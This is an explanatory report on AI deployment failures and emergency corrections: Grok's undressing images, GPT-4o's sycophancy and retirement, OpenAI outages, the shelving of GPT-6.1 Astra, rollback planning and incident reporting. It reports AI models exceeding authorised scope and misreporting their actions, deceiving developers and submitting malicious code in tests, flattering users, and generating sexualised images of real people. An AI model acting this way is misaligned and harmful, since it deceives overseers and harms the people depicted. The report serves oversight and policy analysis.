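Some of the emergency measures probably helped the checks. Rate limits reduce the number of times an abuser can reword a request, and a queue gives both the generator and the checks more time. OpenAI's design checks a finished picture before the user sees it, so a shortage of checking capacity should have delayed pictures rather than let them through unchecked. That assumes the system withheld pictures it could not check, which OpenAI has not confirmed. The sign-up problems could have weakened the checks, because a company also uses sign-up to recognise people it has already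 banned. It is not known whether the overloaded database interfered with this.

Even if the checks kept up with traffic, they would have let more forbidden pictures through as it rose. If one in 10,000 of the week's 700 million requests sought a forbidden picture, and the checks missed 2.9 percent of these, as they did in outside testing, about 2,000 forbidden pictures would have reached users.

The craze also tested OpenAI's rules in ways that had little to do with volume. ChatGPT refused to imitate a living artist by name, but people could still ask for the style of Studio Ghibli, even though its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki was alive. OpenAI had also loosened its policy on public figures. It had tried to block all pictures of them in DALL·E, but the new generator allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out. Ghibli-style pictures of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi,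 circulated widely.

Family photographs were a harder case because many include children, and OpenAI's classifier was designed to label any realistic picture with both a child and an adult as "child". Under the launch rule, ChatGPT should have refused to redraw such pictures. But Srinivas Narayanan, a vice president of engineering at OpenAI, told Orosz that his whole family in India was sharing old pictures that ChatGPT had redrawn. The rule thus applied to one of the most popular uses of the product, though testers might have expected it to affect few people. OpenAI has not disclosed how many parents it turned away, or how many pictures of children it redrew because the classifier missed them.

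### Grok's image editing

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which then also owned the social network X, formerly Twitter. In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph, and Grok automatically posted the result publicly, whereas a ChatGPT user had to save a picture and decide to publish it somewhere.

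On December 31, Musk shared two Grok pictures, one of himself in a bikini and one of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Requests then surged, and Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). Many users asked Grok to undress real women and children.

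X would have needed about 490 moderators on duty each day to check every picture before it appeared, even if each made a thousand decisions. But typical requests were as simple as "remove her clothes" or "put her in underwear", Kapoor (2026) reported for the broadcaster DW in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. A classifier that checked only the request could have stopped many of these without a moderator, before Grok generated an image.

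On January 8, X limited image creation by Grok's account to people who paid for certain features, which greatly reduced the number of pictures. X said it could hold paying users accountable if they broke the law, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. This is partly right, since payment makes abusers easier to identify and new accounts more expensive. But paying users could still undress people in images, and critics accused X of charging for the abuse.

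On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes such as bikinis for any user, paying or not. X also began blocking users from generating such pictures on its platform in places where they are illegal. Afterwards, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual pictures in private.

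IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit AI images were still available on the platform. Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised pictures of people even when the user said that they had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Such a request contains enough information for the system to refuse it.

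### How many sexualised images?

Because Grok posted its pictures publicly, outsiders could count its failures, which nobody could do for ChatGPT. Three groups tried:

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | New York Times | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 29 to January 8 | December 31 to January 8 | December 25 to January 1 |
| Material examined | Random sample of 20,000 images | 525,000 images from January 1 to 7 | More than 20,000 images |
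| What counted | Men, women or children in sexual positions or revealing clothes, including swimwear | Sexualised women | People in "minimal attire" |
| Share | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | None |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, used AI to help classify its sample. It found 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of which probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to the whole collection, those counts give an estimated total of about three million sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

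With a random sample this large, sampling error in the first figure would be only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on only 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would widen that range in both directions. OpenAI's trouble telling young-looking adults from children suggests that such mistakes are common.

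The Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to identify which were sexual, then had people check a selection. Its figure of at least 1.8 million is lower partly because it left out men and children, and partly because the Times chose a cautious estimate. The two totals don't contradict each other, because the Times gave a minimum for women and the three million is an estimate for everyone under a broad definition.

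Neither group measured consent. The Center's definition of sexualised might cover Musk's bikini picture of himself and the picture of a model who asked Grok to change her own swimsuit. Nobody knows how many of the pictures were consensual, though Conger and colleagues found many victims who were ordinary users, as well as musicians, actresses and influencers. Both estimates also leave out everything people made in the private app and on the website, so Grok's total output could be higher.

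AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, started from 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok, according to Computer Weekly. More than half of the images it analyzed showed people in minimal attire, and most of the period it studied came before Musk's posts on December 31. But many of these images may date from the last two days of that period, when requests soared, so the result is only weak evidence that the problem was common before the surge.

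If 41 percent of Grok's pictures had already been sexualised images of women before Musk's posts, it would have made about 128,000 of them in nine days without any surge. Even this lowest estimate is about three times the 43,000 videos hosted by Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, at the height of its popularity in 2023.

### A bad forecast or a chosen risk?

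xAI clearly did not expect so much use. The number of pictures rose fourteenfold within days, and Musk wrote that heavy growth was causing "occasional slowdowns" and that more computers were coming online. This is evidence about servers. The evidence about safety points mostly to decisions that xAI had made before the surge.

The most detailed account is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin that drew on internal documents and more than half a dozen former employees. It reports that safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Some of those staff could not work out which team at xAI to contact. In June 2025, users publicly complained that Grok was undressing women, and one of their posts drew more than 27 million views.

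X's existing filters relied mainly on matching known child abuse images, a method that cannot detect an image Grok has just generated.

xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to two of the Post's sources, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. This comparison is striking but easy to misuse. The team's job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, and other staff at X moderated content, so its size does not tell us how many people could have dealt with pictures. Perhaps more important is that three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December, the same month in which the editing tools came to X.

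xAI had meanwhile become more willing to produce sexual material. It had at first advised several teams to skip such material when labelling examples, so that Grok would not learn to make it, but it dropped this advice by the summer of 2025. A person who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok had complied with about 90 percent of requests to "undress" someone since that spring. If that is roughly right, the main fault existed long before Grok was popular. At the time, Musk was pressing employees to increase the number of seconds people spent with the chatbot.

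The company was slow to admit a problem. It initially answered journalists' questions only with "legacy media lies". Musk said he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok. This does not contradict the Center's findings, because the Center also counted children in sexual positions or revealing clothes. Musk also suggested that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected. Microsoft had similarly blamed a coordinated attack for Tay's behaviour, but asking an image editor to put a woman in underwear requires no hacking.

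X acted more slowly than Microsoft, which had taken Tay offline within about 16 hours. X restricted the feature to paying users eight days after Musk's posts and announced a block on undressing real people six days later. In the meantime, Musk celebrated Grok's rise in the app stores, where its average daily downloads between January 1 and 19 were 72 percent higher than in the same part of December.

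The case against xAI has gaps. Many of the Post's sources spoke anonymously, and former employees may have grievances. The company did not answer the newspaper's questions, and no internal forecast has become public that would show how much use it expected or how it weighed the warnings. Managers may have accepted some sexual content without ever imagining that users would digitally undress thousands of children.

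But the warnings had covered exactly this risk. Grok already complied with requests to undress people in images before the surge, which determined how many people were harmed. A better traffic forecast would have given xAI more computers and perhaps more moderators, but it would not have stopped Grok from complying. The published evidence suggests that xAI mostly chose to take this risk. xAI later began advertising jobs for people to build models that detect abuse, spam and harm to children, which fits this reading. OpenAI already had such classifiers when its own image generator went viral.

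Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, goes further and argues that xAI removed its guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Her strongest evidence is X's own risk assessments, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to produce every year. X had produced three. None mentioned Grok, the product that went on to cause the harm, as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". This could reflect carelessness or a decision to ignore the risks.

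### Regulators and the EU ban

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on January 10 and 11, before X announced its block on undressing. The UK media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general opened one two days later. The European Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act later that month. X also faced investigations under European data protection law (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*).

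These investigations have moved far more slowly than the images spread. Ofcom (2026) called X's January changes "a welcome development" but continued its work. In October, it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some users who had not proved their age could see pornography on X. The company then fixed this problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. By then, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding that X broke the law. If it does find a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

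Ofcom also cannot investigate the separate Grok service, where many of the pictures are now made, for producing illegal images. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that British law does not cover that kind of generation. If X stops people from making undressed images of someone in public but Grok's app lets them do so in private, Ofcom may see an improvement even though part of the abuse has only moved to the app.

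The European Commission had not reached a decision by December 3, 2026, when Vergnolle's article appeared. She argues that if regulators cannot enforce the existing law in a case involving sexual images of children, they are unlikely to be able to enforce it for disputed harms such as disinformation.

EU lawmakers, meanwhile, agreed in May to add a ban on "nudification" to the AI Act. The amendment entered into force on July 27 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*), and after a grace period, the ban has applied since December 2 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It prohibits companies from selling AI systems in the EU that are meant to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such use (Law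 Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026).

This second part matters most for general-purpose products such as Grok and ChatGPT, which nobody sells as undressing tools. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. A generator that readily undresses people on request would be hard to defend under this rule. The rule is less clear for a company whose checks work at normal traffic but fall behind in a surge. A regulator could reasonably ask whether the company had tested the checks at several times the expected load, and whether they block pictures or let them through when they fail.

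Violating the EU's ban on AI nudification can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day, researchers working for Green members of the European Parliament found nine of the ten most popular nudification websites still online. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are keeping such tools from spreading.

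One day is too little time to judge a ban, but Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* had already warned that authorities lacked some of the powers to enforce it. Markéta Gregorová, one of the lawmakers who negotiated the rule, expected it to cost most AI companies very little because they already have safeguards against these images. That reasoning doesn't apply to the sites that were still online, because undressing people is their whole business. Shultz and colleagues recommend pressuring the companies these sites depend on, including app stores, payment providers and web hosts. They also want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

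## Restricting, reverting or withdrawing a popular model

A company that hosts its model can still correct it after millions of people have started using it. Mild corrections are quick but often leave part of the fault in place, while thorough ones interrupt people who have done nothing wrong, and interrupt more of them when the model is popular.

### Five emergency measures

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, was an early attempt to plan for restricting or withdrawing a released model. It borrows from incident response in cybersecurity. Under its framework, a developer that discovers a dangerous capability, behaviour or use in a released model can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, reduce what the model can do, prohibit certain uses or shut it down. The framework was written for catastrophic risks and hosted models, and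 has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery.

Companies have since needed similar tools for faults that are far from catastrophic, such as a chatbot that flatters people. Ordered by severity, the main measures are:

| Measure | Time to carry out | What it can fix | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change instructions or filters | Minutes to hours | A tone, topic or type of request that staff can describe | Some legitimate answers |
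| Cap use | Minutes to hours | Repeated attempts, faults in long sessions, overload | Long or heavy work |
| Limit who has access | Hours to days | Abuse by new, anonymous or suspicious accounts | Everything, for those shut out |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day | A fault that came with the new version | The new version's improvements |
| Shut the service | Minutes to hours, if the controls work | Any fault, while the service is off | Everything |

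The times are rough estimates, measured from when the company decides to act. Deciding can take much longer, as when X took eight days to restrict Grok's public image editing to paying users.

A company can change its chatbot's instructions quickly because they are usually in a system prompt, a text the model receives before every conversation. Adding a sentence to it affects all later answers without retraining, but may only weaken habits the model acquired in training. Limits on conversation length work well against faults that appear only in long sessions, which is why Microsoft's turn limits helped with Bing Chat, but they don't prevent a harmful answer to a first question.

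Limits on access can be gentler than a ban. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to be able to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A wrongly flagged user keeps the account but may never learn why the model has become less helpful.

Reverting to an earlier version removes the new version's faults but brings back the old one's, including its vulnerability to any jailbreaks that the new version blocked. Businesses that have adapted their software to the new version have to adapt it again.

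Microsoft's shutdown of Tay did little harm to users because hardly anyone's work depended on it, but shutting down an API also stops the products that other companies have built on it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommended that developers establish with customers in advance that they may do this. That would settle who is allowed to act, but a customer whose product stops working would still need a replacement.

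### GPT-4o's sycophancy

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported users' delusions.

The fault came from training. OpenAI improves a model partly by scoring its answers with several reward signals and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often reveals a real mistake, but people also tend to reward agreement. Although each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy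 in check.

OpenAI's checks before the launch produced conflicting evidence:

- **Automated tests** generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.
- **A user trial**, in which a small number of people tried the new version, suggested that they liked it.
- **Expert testers** did not explicitly report sycophancy. Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off.
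- **Safety tests** that could block a launch concentrated on direct harm by malicious users.

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It chose the numbers, which it later called the wrong decision.

A bigger user trial would not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and many people like flattery. Ten times as many participants would only have measured their approval more precisely. The failure was also more common than those the rule of three describes. VentureBeat reported that the model uncritically praised virtually any idea, so the testers had probably seen this many times without counting it as a fault.

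| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | Monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback |
| Late Sunday, April 27 | Changed the system prompt |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a full rollback |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Announced that users were back on an earlier version |

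The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Conditions were close to ideal, since the older version had been serving everyone only a few days earlier. OpenAI sensibly combined the rollback with a new system prompt, which removed much of the harm while the slower but more thorough rollback was under way.

OpenAI did not say which signal first convinced it that something was wrong. As with Bing Chat's insults, abuse monitoring would have helped little. The large audience probably made the fault easier to notice, since complaints were widespread within days, but it also meant that far more people encountered it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the fault, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

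In that first account, OpenAI mainly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, published on May 2, it described its tests and admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to test for sycophancy, announce even small updates and let volunteers try some versions earlier. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them well. Until then, it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases.

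### The return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was much harder to remove than its faulty update. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and began retiring GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Users lost the old models as soon as they received the new one, and their existing conversations opened in GPT-5, as Willison (2025) described in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. OpenAI made the change partly to spare users from choosing between many confusingly named models, not in response to an emergency.

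Users protested at once. One wrote on Reddit, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Others complained of disrupted routines or said they had cancelled their subscriptions (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). The day after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. By August 12, all paying users had it again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" of any future removal. He conceded that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

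*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest against GPT-4o's removal, found that people protested for two main reasons. Some had built the model into their work and were less productive without it. Others were attached to it as a companion and grieved its loss. Losing the choice of model turned these private complaints into a public campaign. A notice period would help the first group move their work, but it would do less for people who think of the model as a friend.

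Users' attachment to GPT-4o was itself a safety concern. Days before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. According to VentureBeat, a critic named Terre argued that the campaign to keep the model was evidence of the problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This may be true of some users, but people also protest when a company removes a useful tool, so the number of complaints doesn't measure how many users the model was harming.

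Suddenly removing a model can hurt the same vulnerable people. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison quoted, pointed out that someone who relied on the model for life advice could experience its disappearance as a sudden loss. Altman estimated that "way under" 1 percent of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT, but with 700 million weekly users, even 0.1 percent would be 700,000 people. A company that withdraws such a model for safety reasons should probably also prepare help for these users.

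OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time, and permanently, on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced the date only 15 days in advance. Developers usually get much more notice. For instance, OpenAI told API customers on June 2, 2026 that it would shut down a small image model on December 1, six months later.

By the time of the announcement, only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. Users protested again, in what Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) called a revolt, but OpenAI did not reverse the decision. It said GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had the warmth and creative help that GPT-4o's supporters had asked for. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Both models remained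 available through the API.

People still resented how OpenAI handled these changes well after the removal. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) categorized about 57,400 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 30 percent were about either people's experiences with the model or their view of OpenAI's response and trustworthiness. Another group of posts was about notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether replacements were ready. The posts come from campaigners, so they don't show what most ChatGPT users thought.

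OpenAI could reverse the April update more easily than it could remove GPT-4o itself, probably because few people come to depend on a version in five days. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for more than a year when OpenAI first removed it. If OpenAI had found a serious danger in the model then, it would have had to withdraw the model without notice and resist the same pressure to restore it.

### A data leak and a locked control system

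Even when a company is willing to act, its own systems can cause an emergency or prevent the company from fixing one. OpenAI's systems caused an emergency in March 2023 and prevented a repair in December 2024. Both incidents involved servers rather than the checks for misuse.

In 2023, OpenAI kept copies of users' details in Redis, a fast data store, to avoid querying its main database for every request. ChatGPT's servers shared a pool of connections to Redis, and each connection returned answers in the order of the requests. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, a bug in an open-source library could leave the answer in the connection, and the next request, perhaps for a different user, could receive it. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI accidentally introduced a change that greatly increased the number of cancelled requests.

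Some users then saw the titles of strangers' conversations, and possibly the first message of a stranger's new conversation. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline that day and restored the chatbot before the list of past conversations. In its account of the incident, it disclosed that the bug might also have exposed payment-related details of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached someone else.

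Shutting down the service was the right decision. Every further minute online could have exposed more people's data, and changing the model's instructions would not have helped because the fault lay outside the model. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the leak among other concerns. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy until April 28, far longer than during OpenAI's own shutdown.

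The failure on December 11, 2024 began with a new tool that monitored the state of OpenAI's machines, not misuse. OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of machines managed with software called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a data plane, which answers users' requests, and a control plane, which engineers use to start, stop and replace programs. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, a faulty setting in the new tool made every machine send resource-intensive queries to its cluster's control plane.

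Each query took more work in a larger cluster, and larger clusters also had more machines sending queries. If the work per query rose in proportion to cluster size, a cluster with 50 times as many machines would have had 2,500 times the load. This is why OpenAI noticed nothing wrong when it tried the tool on a test cluster the day before. Its engineers had also checked how much memory and processing power the tool would use, but not how much load it would put on the control plane.

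A second safeguard then hid the problem. Programs in a cluster find each other through a directory called DNS, which depended on the control plane. Each machine stored recent addresses, so ChatGPT kept working after control planes had begun to fail. Those addresses expired over about 20 minutes, and by then the tool had reached every cluster.

OpenAI found the cause almost at once:

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
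|---|---|
| 2:51 p.m. | The tool begins to reach the clusters |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | Engineers identify the cause, and the first customers notice problems |
| 3:20 p.m. | The tool reaches the last clusters |
| 4:36 p.m. | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:01 p.m. | ChatGPT recovers fully |
| 7:38 p.m. | The last clusters recover |

The engineers found the cause in three minutes but needed more than four hours to undo it. To remove the tool, they had to send a command through the control plane, which was too overloaded to accept it. They simultaneously shrank the clusters to reduce the number of queries, blocked new queries to the control plane, and gave it more servers. Eventually they regained enough control to remove the tool. Some clusters then had problems again because many programs tried to restart and download what they needed at the same moment.

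OpenAI did not report any effect on its misuse checks, so the lesson for safety is an inference, though a fairly strong one. A company replacing a dangerous model would presumably have to send commands through a similar control system. If a surge in traffic has overloaded that system, a rollback that normally takes a day might not even start. The company could still block all requests before they reach the model, but it would then be using the harshest measure because the milder ones had failed.

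Among other things, OpenAI promised to roll out infrastructure changes in stages, give engineers emergency access to the control plane, and deliberately deploy bad changes to test whether its systems reverse them. These tests would be most informative under heavy load, because the December fault appeared only in large clusters.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

No customers lose a service when a company stops a model before its release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

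Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala (2026), *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether it stayed within the limits of what a user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, reports that the model used outside tools and services beyond its task without asking permission, and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done. These faults are worse together, because a user who receives a false report can't tell that the model has exceeded its instructions.

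The decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the sycophancy episode to let bad behaviour block a launch. It was easier than the April 2025 decision because this time the company had test scores to support it, and no favourable user trial is known to have contradicted them.

Stopping early still had drawbacks. OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). But nobody had built a product on GPT-6.1 Astra or become attached to it. OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for future versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The cancellation therefore delayed customers' access to a new Astra model by at most about seven weeks.

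Earlier that summer, OpenAI had also acted on unreleased models. In August, it paused some internal activities because it could not rule out that the coming GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated another unreleased model, which had played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That attack shows that an unreleased model can still damage outside systems during its developer's own tests.

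Meanwhile GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, although the evidence about its safety was mixed. Jackson noted that on the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on simulated tasks in which GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In these tasks, the model invented identities to deceive software developers and submitted malicious code. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra had stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company, it had been flagged for serious misbehaviour roughly half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

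The two sets of tests used different tasks, so both results may be right. But a company probably needs much stronger evidence to withdraw a model that customers use than to withhold one they have never tried. This makes the decision before release especially important, and OpenAI made it alone. Jackson praised OpenAI's decision but argued that governments should assess such models, because competitors have strong financial reasons to decide differently. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, and called for independent oversight. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed would not necessarily remove the underlying problem.

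### Keeping an older model ready

A company can make withdrawing a model less disruptive by keeping an older one ready to take over. Just storing the older model's weights costs almost nothing, since a trillion weights at one byte each fit on a single hard drive. Keeping the model loaded on GPUs is expensive, because those GPUs can't be used for anything else.

A company that needs 10,000 GPUs to serve its current model would need another 10,000 to run a complete duplicate service with the older one, and these would sit idle almost all the time. Few companies could justify this when GPUs are scarce. In August 2025, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them. GPT-4.5 was one of the models OpenAI brought back that month, but the company offered it only on its most expensive personal plan because, in Altman's words, "it costs a lot of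 GPUs".

Instead, the company could keep the older model running on 200 GPUs and convert the others if it has to roll back. It would need no duplicate hardware, because the old model can use the GPUs that become free as users leave the new one. If engineers convert a tenth of the GPUs at a time, and each batch takes 45 minutes to empty, reload and check, the rollback takes seven and a half hours. A tenth of the capacity is unavailable during that time, so in a surge the company would also have to limit use.

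Reverting to an older model may take more computing power for the same work. On a benchmark of long professional tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to Rojas. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* attributes some of the saving to shorter outputs. If computing use fell in proportion to cost, a company reverting to the old model would need more than three times as many GPUs for such tasks. Without the extra GPUs, it would have to turn away over two thirds of that work. The difference may be much smaller for everyday chats. The company could also choose a smaller model as its backup and accept worse answers for a few days.

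An older model kept in reserve needs working safeguards too. A probe built for one model doesn't work on another, so the company has to keep the older model's probe and test it against jailbreaks discovered since. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also checks all tool use for signs that the model itself is misbehaving, at what it calls "significant compute cost". A fallback model with similar abilities would presumably need the same checks.

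For most companies, the best compromise is probably to keep the previous version and its safeguards running on a small number of GPUs for a few months after each release, and to practise switching back to it. They could send it a little real traffic to confirm that it still works. Offering it to the public as a permanent choice would keep it well tested, but would also create another group of people who depend on it.

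### Reporting an incident

Companies that contain a serious failure may also have to report it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply, sets deadlines for the first report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its own:

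| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU code: serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU code: a death | 10 days |
| EU code: serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California: critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California: imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

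The EU code also calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. California defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain kinds of deception by a model. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Deception counts if the model deceives its developer to escape control and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

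Neither set of rules appears to require a report just because a company's misuse checks have fallen behind. A company that lost its classifiers for a day during a surge would have to report only if it found that a serious incident had followed. GPT-4o's sycophancy would probably not have required a report either, unless OpenAI had linked it to a death or serious harm. A leak of personal data like the one in March 2023 falls under the EU's older data protection law, which generally gives companies 72 hours to notify the authorities.

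In the United States, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A regulator enforcing such a law would need to check whether these controls still work under extreme load. In December 2024, a faulty tool at OpenAI blocked the method engineers would ordinarily have used to remove it.

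The reporting deadlines have a similar weakness. Those in the EU code start when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, and California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. A company whose reviewers are two months behind could therefore take two extra months to report a death and still meet the deadline.

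## Leaked weights: release without monitoring or recall

A company whose hosted service is overloaded may learn of a harmful incident months late. If people run copies of its model on their own computers, the company may never learn of such incidents, and each new copy makes the model harder to withdraw.

### What the developer loses

When someone runs leaked weights on a private computer, only that user decides whether to keep a record of what the model writes. The developer has no records for counting violations and no accounts to ban. An abuser can reword a refused request as often as the hardware allows. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

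Many people use open models through a hosting company, which restores part of the monitoring chain:

| | Developer's own service | Another company's service | User's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Developer keeps them | Host may keep them | Only the user can keep them |
| Account bans | Developer can ban | Host can ban, but the user can switch hosts | None |
| Rate limits | Developer sets them | Host sets them | Only the hardware's speed |
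| Separate classifiers | Developer runs them | Host chooses whether to run them | User can switch them off |
| Refusals learned in training | Present | Present unless someone has removed them | Present unless someone has removed them |
| Rollback | Developer can do it | Host can do it | User can choose to do it |

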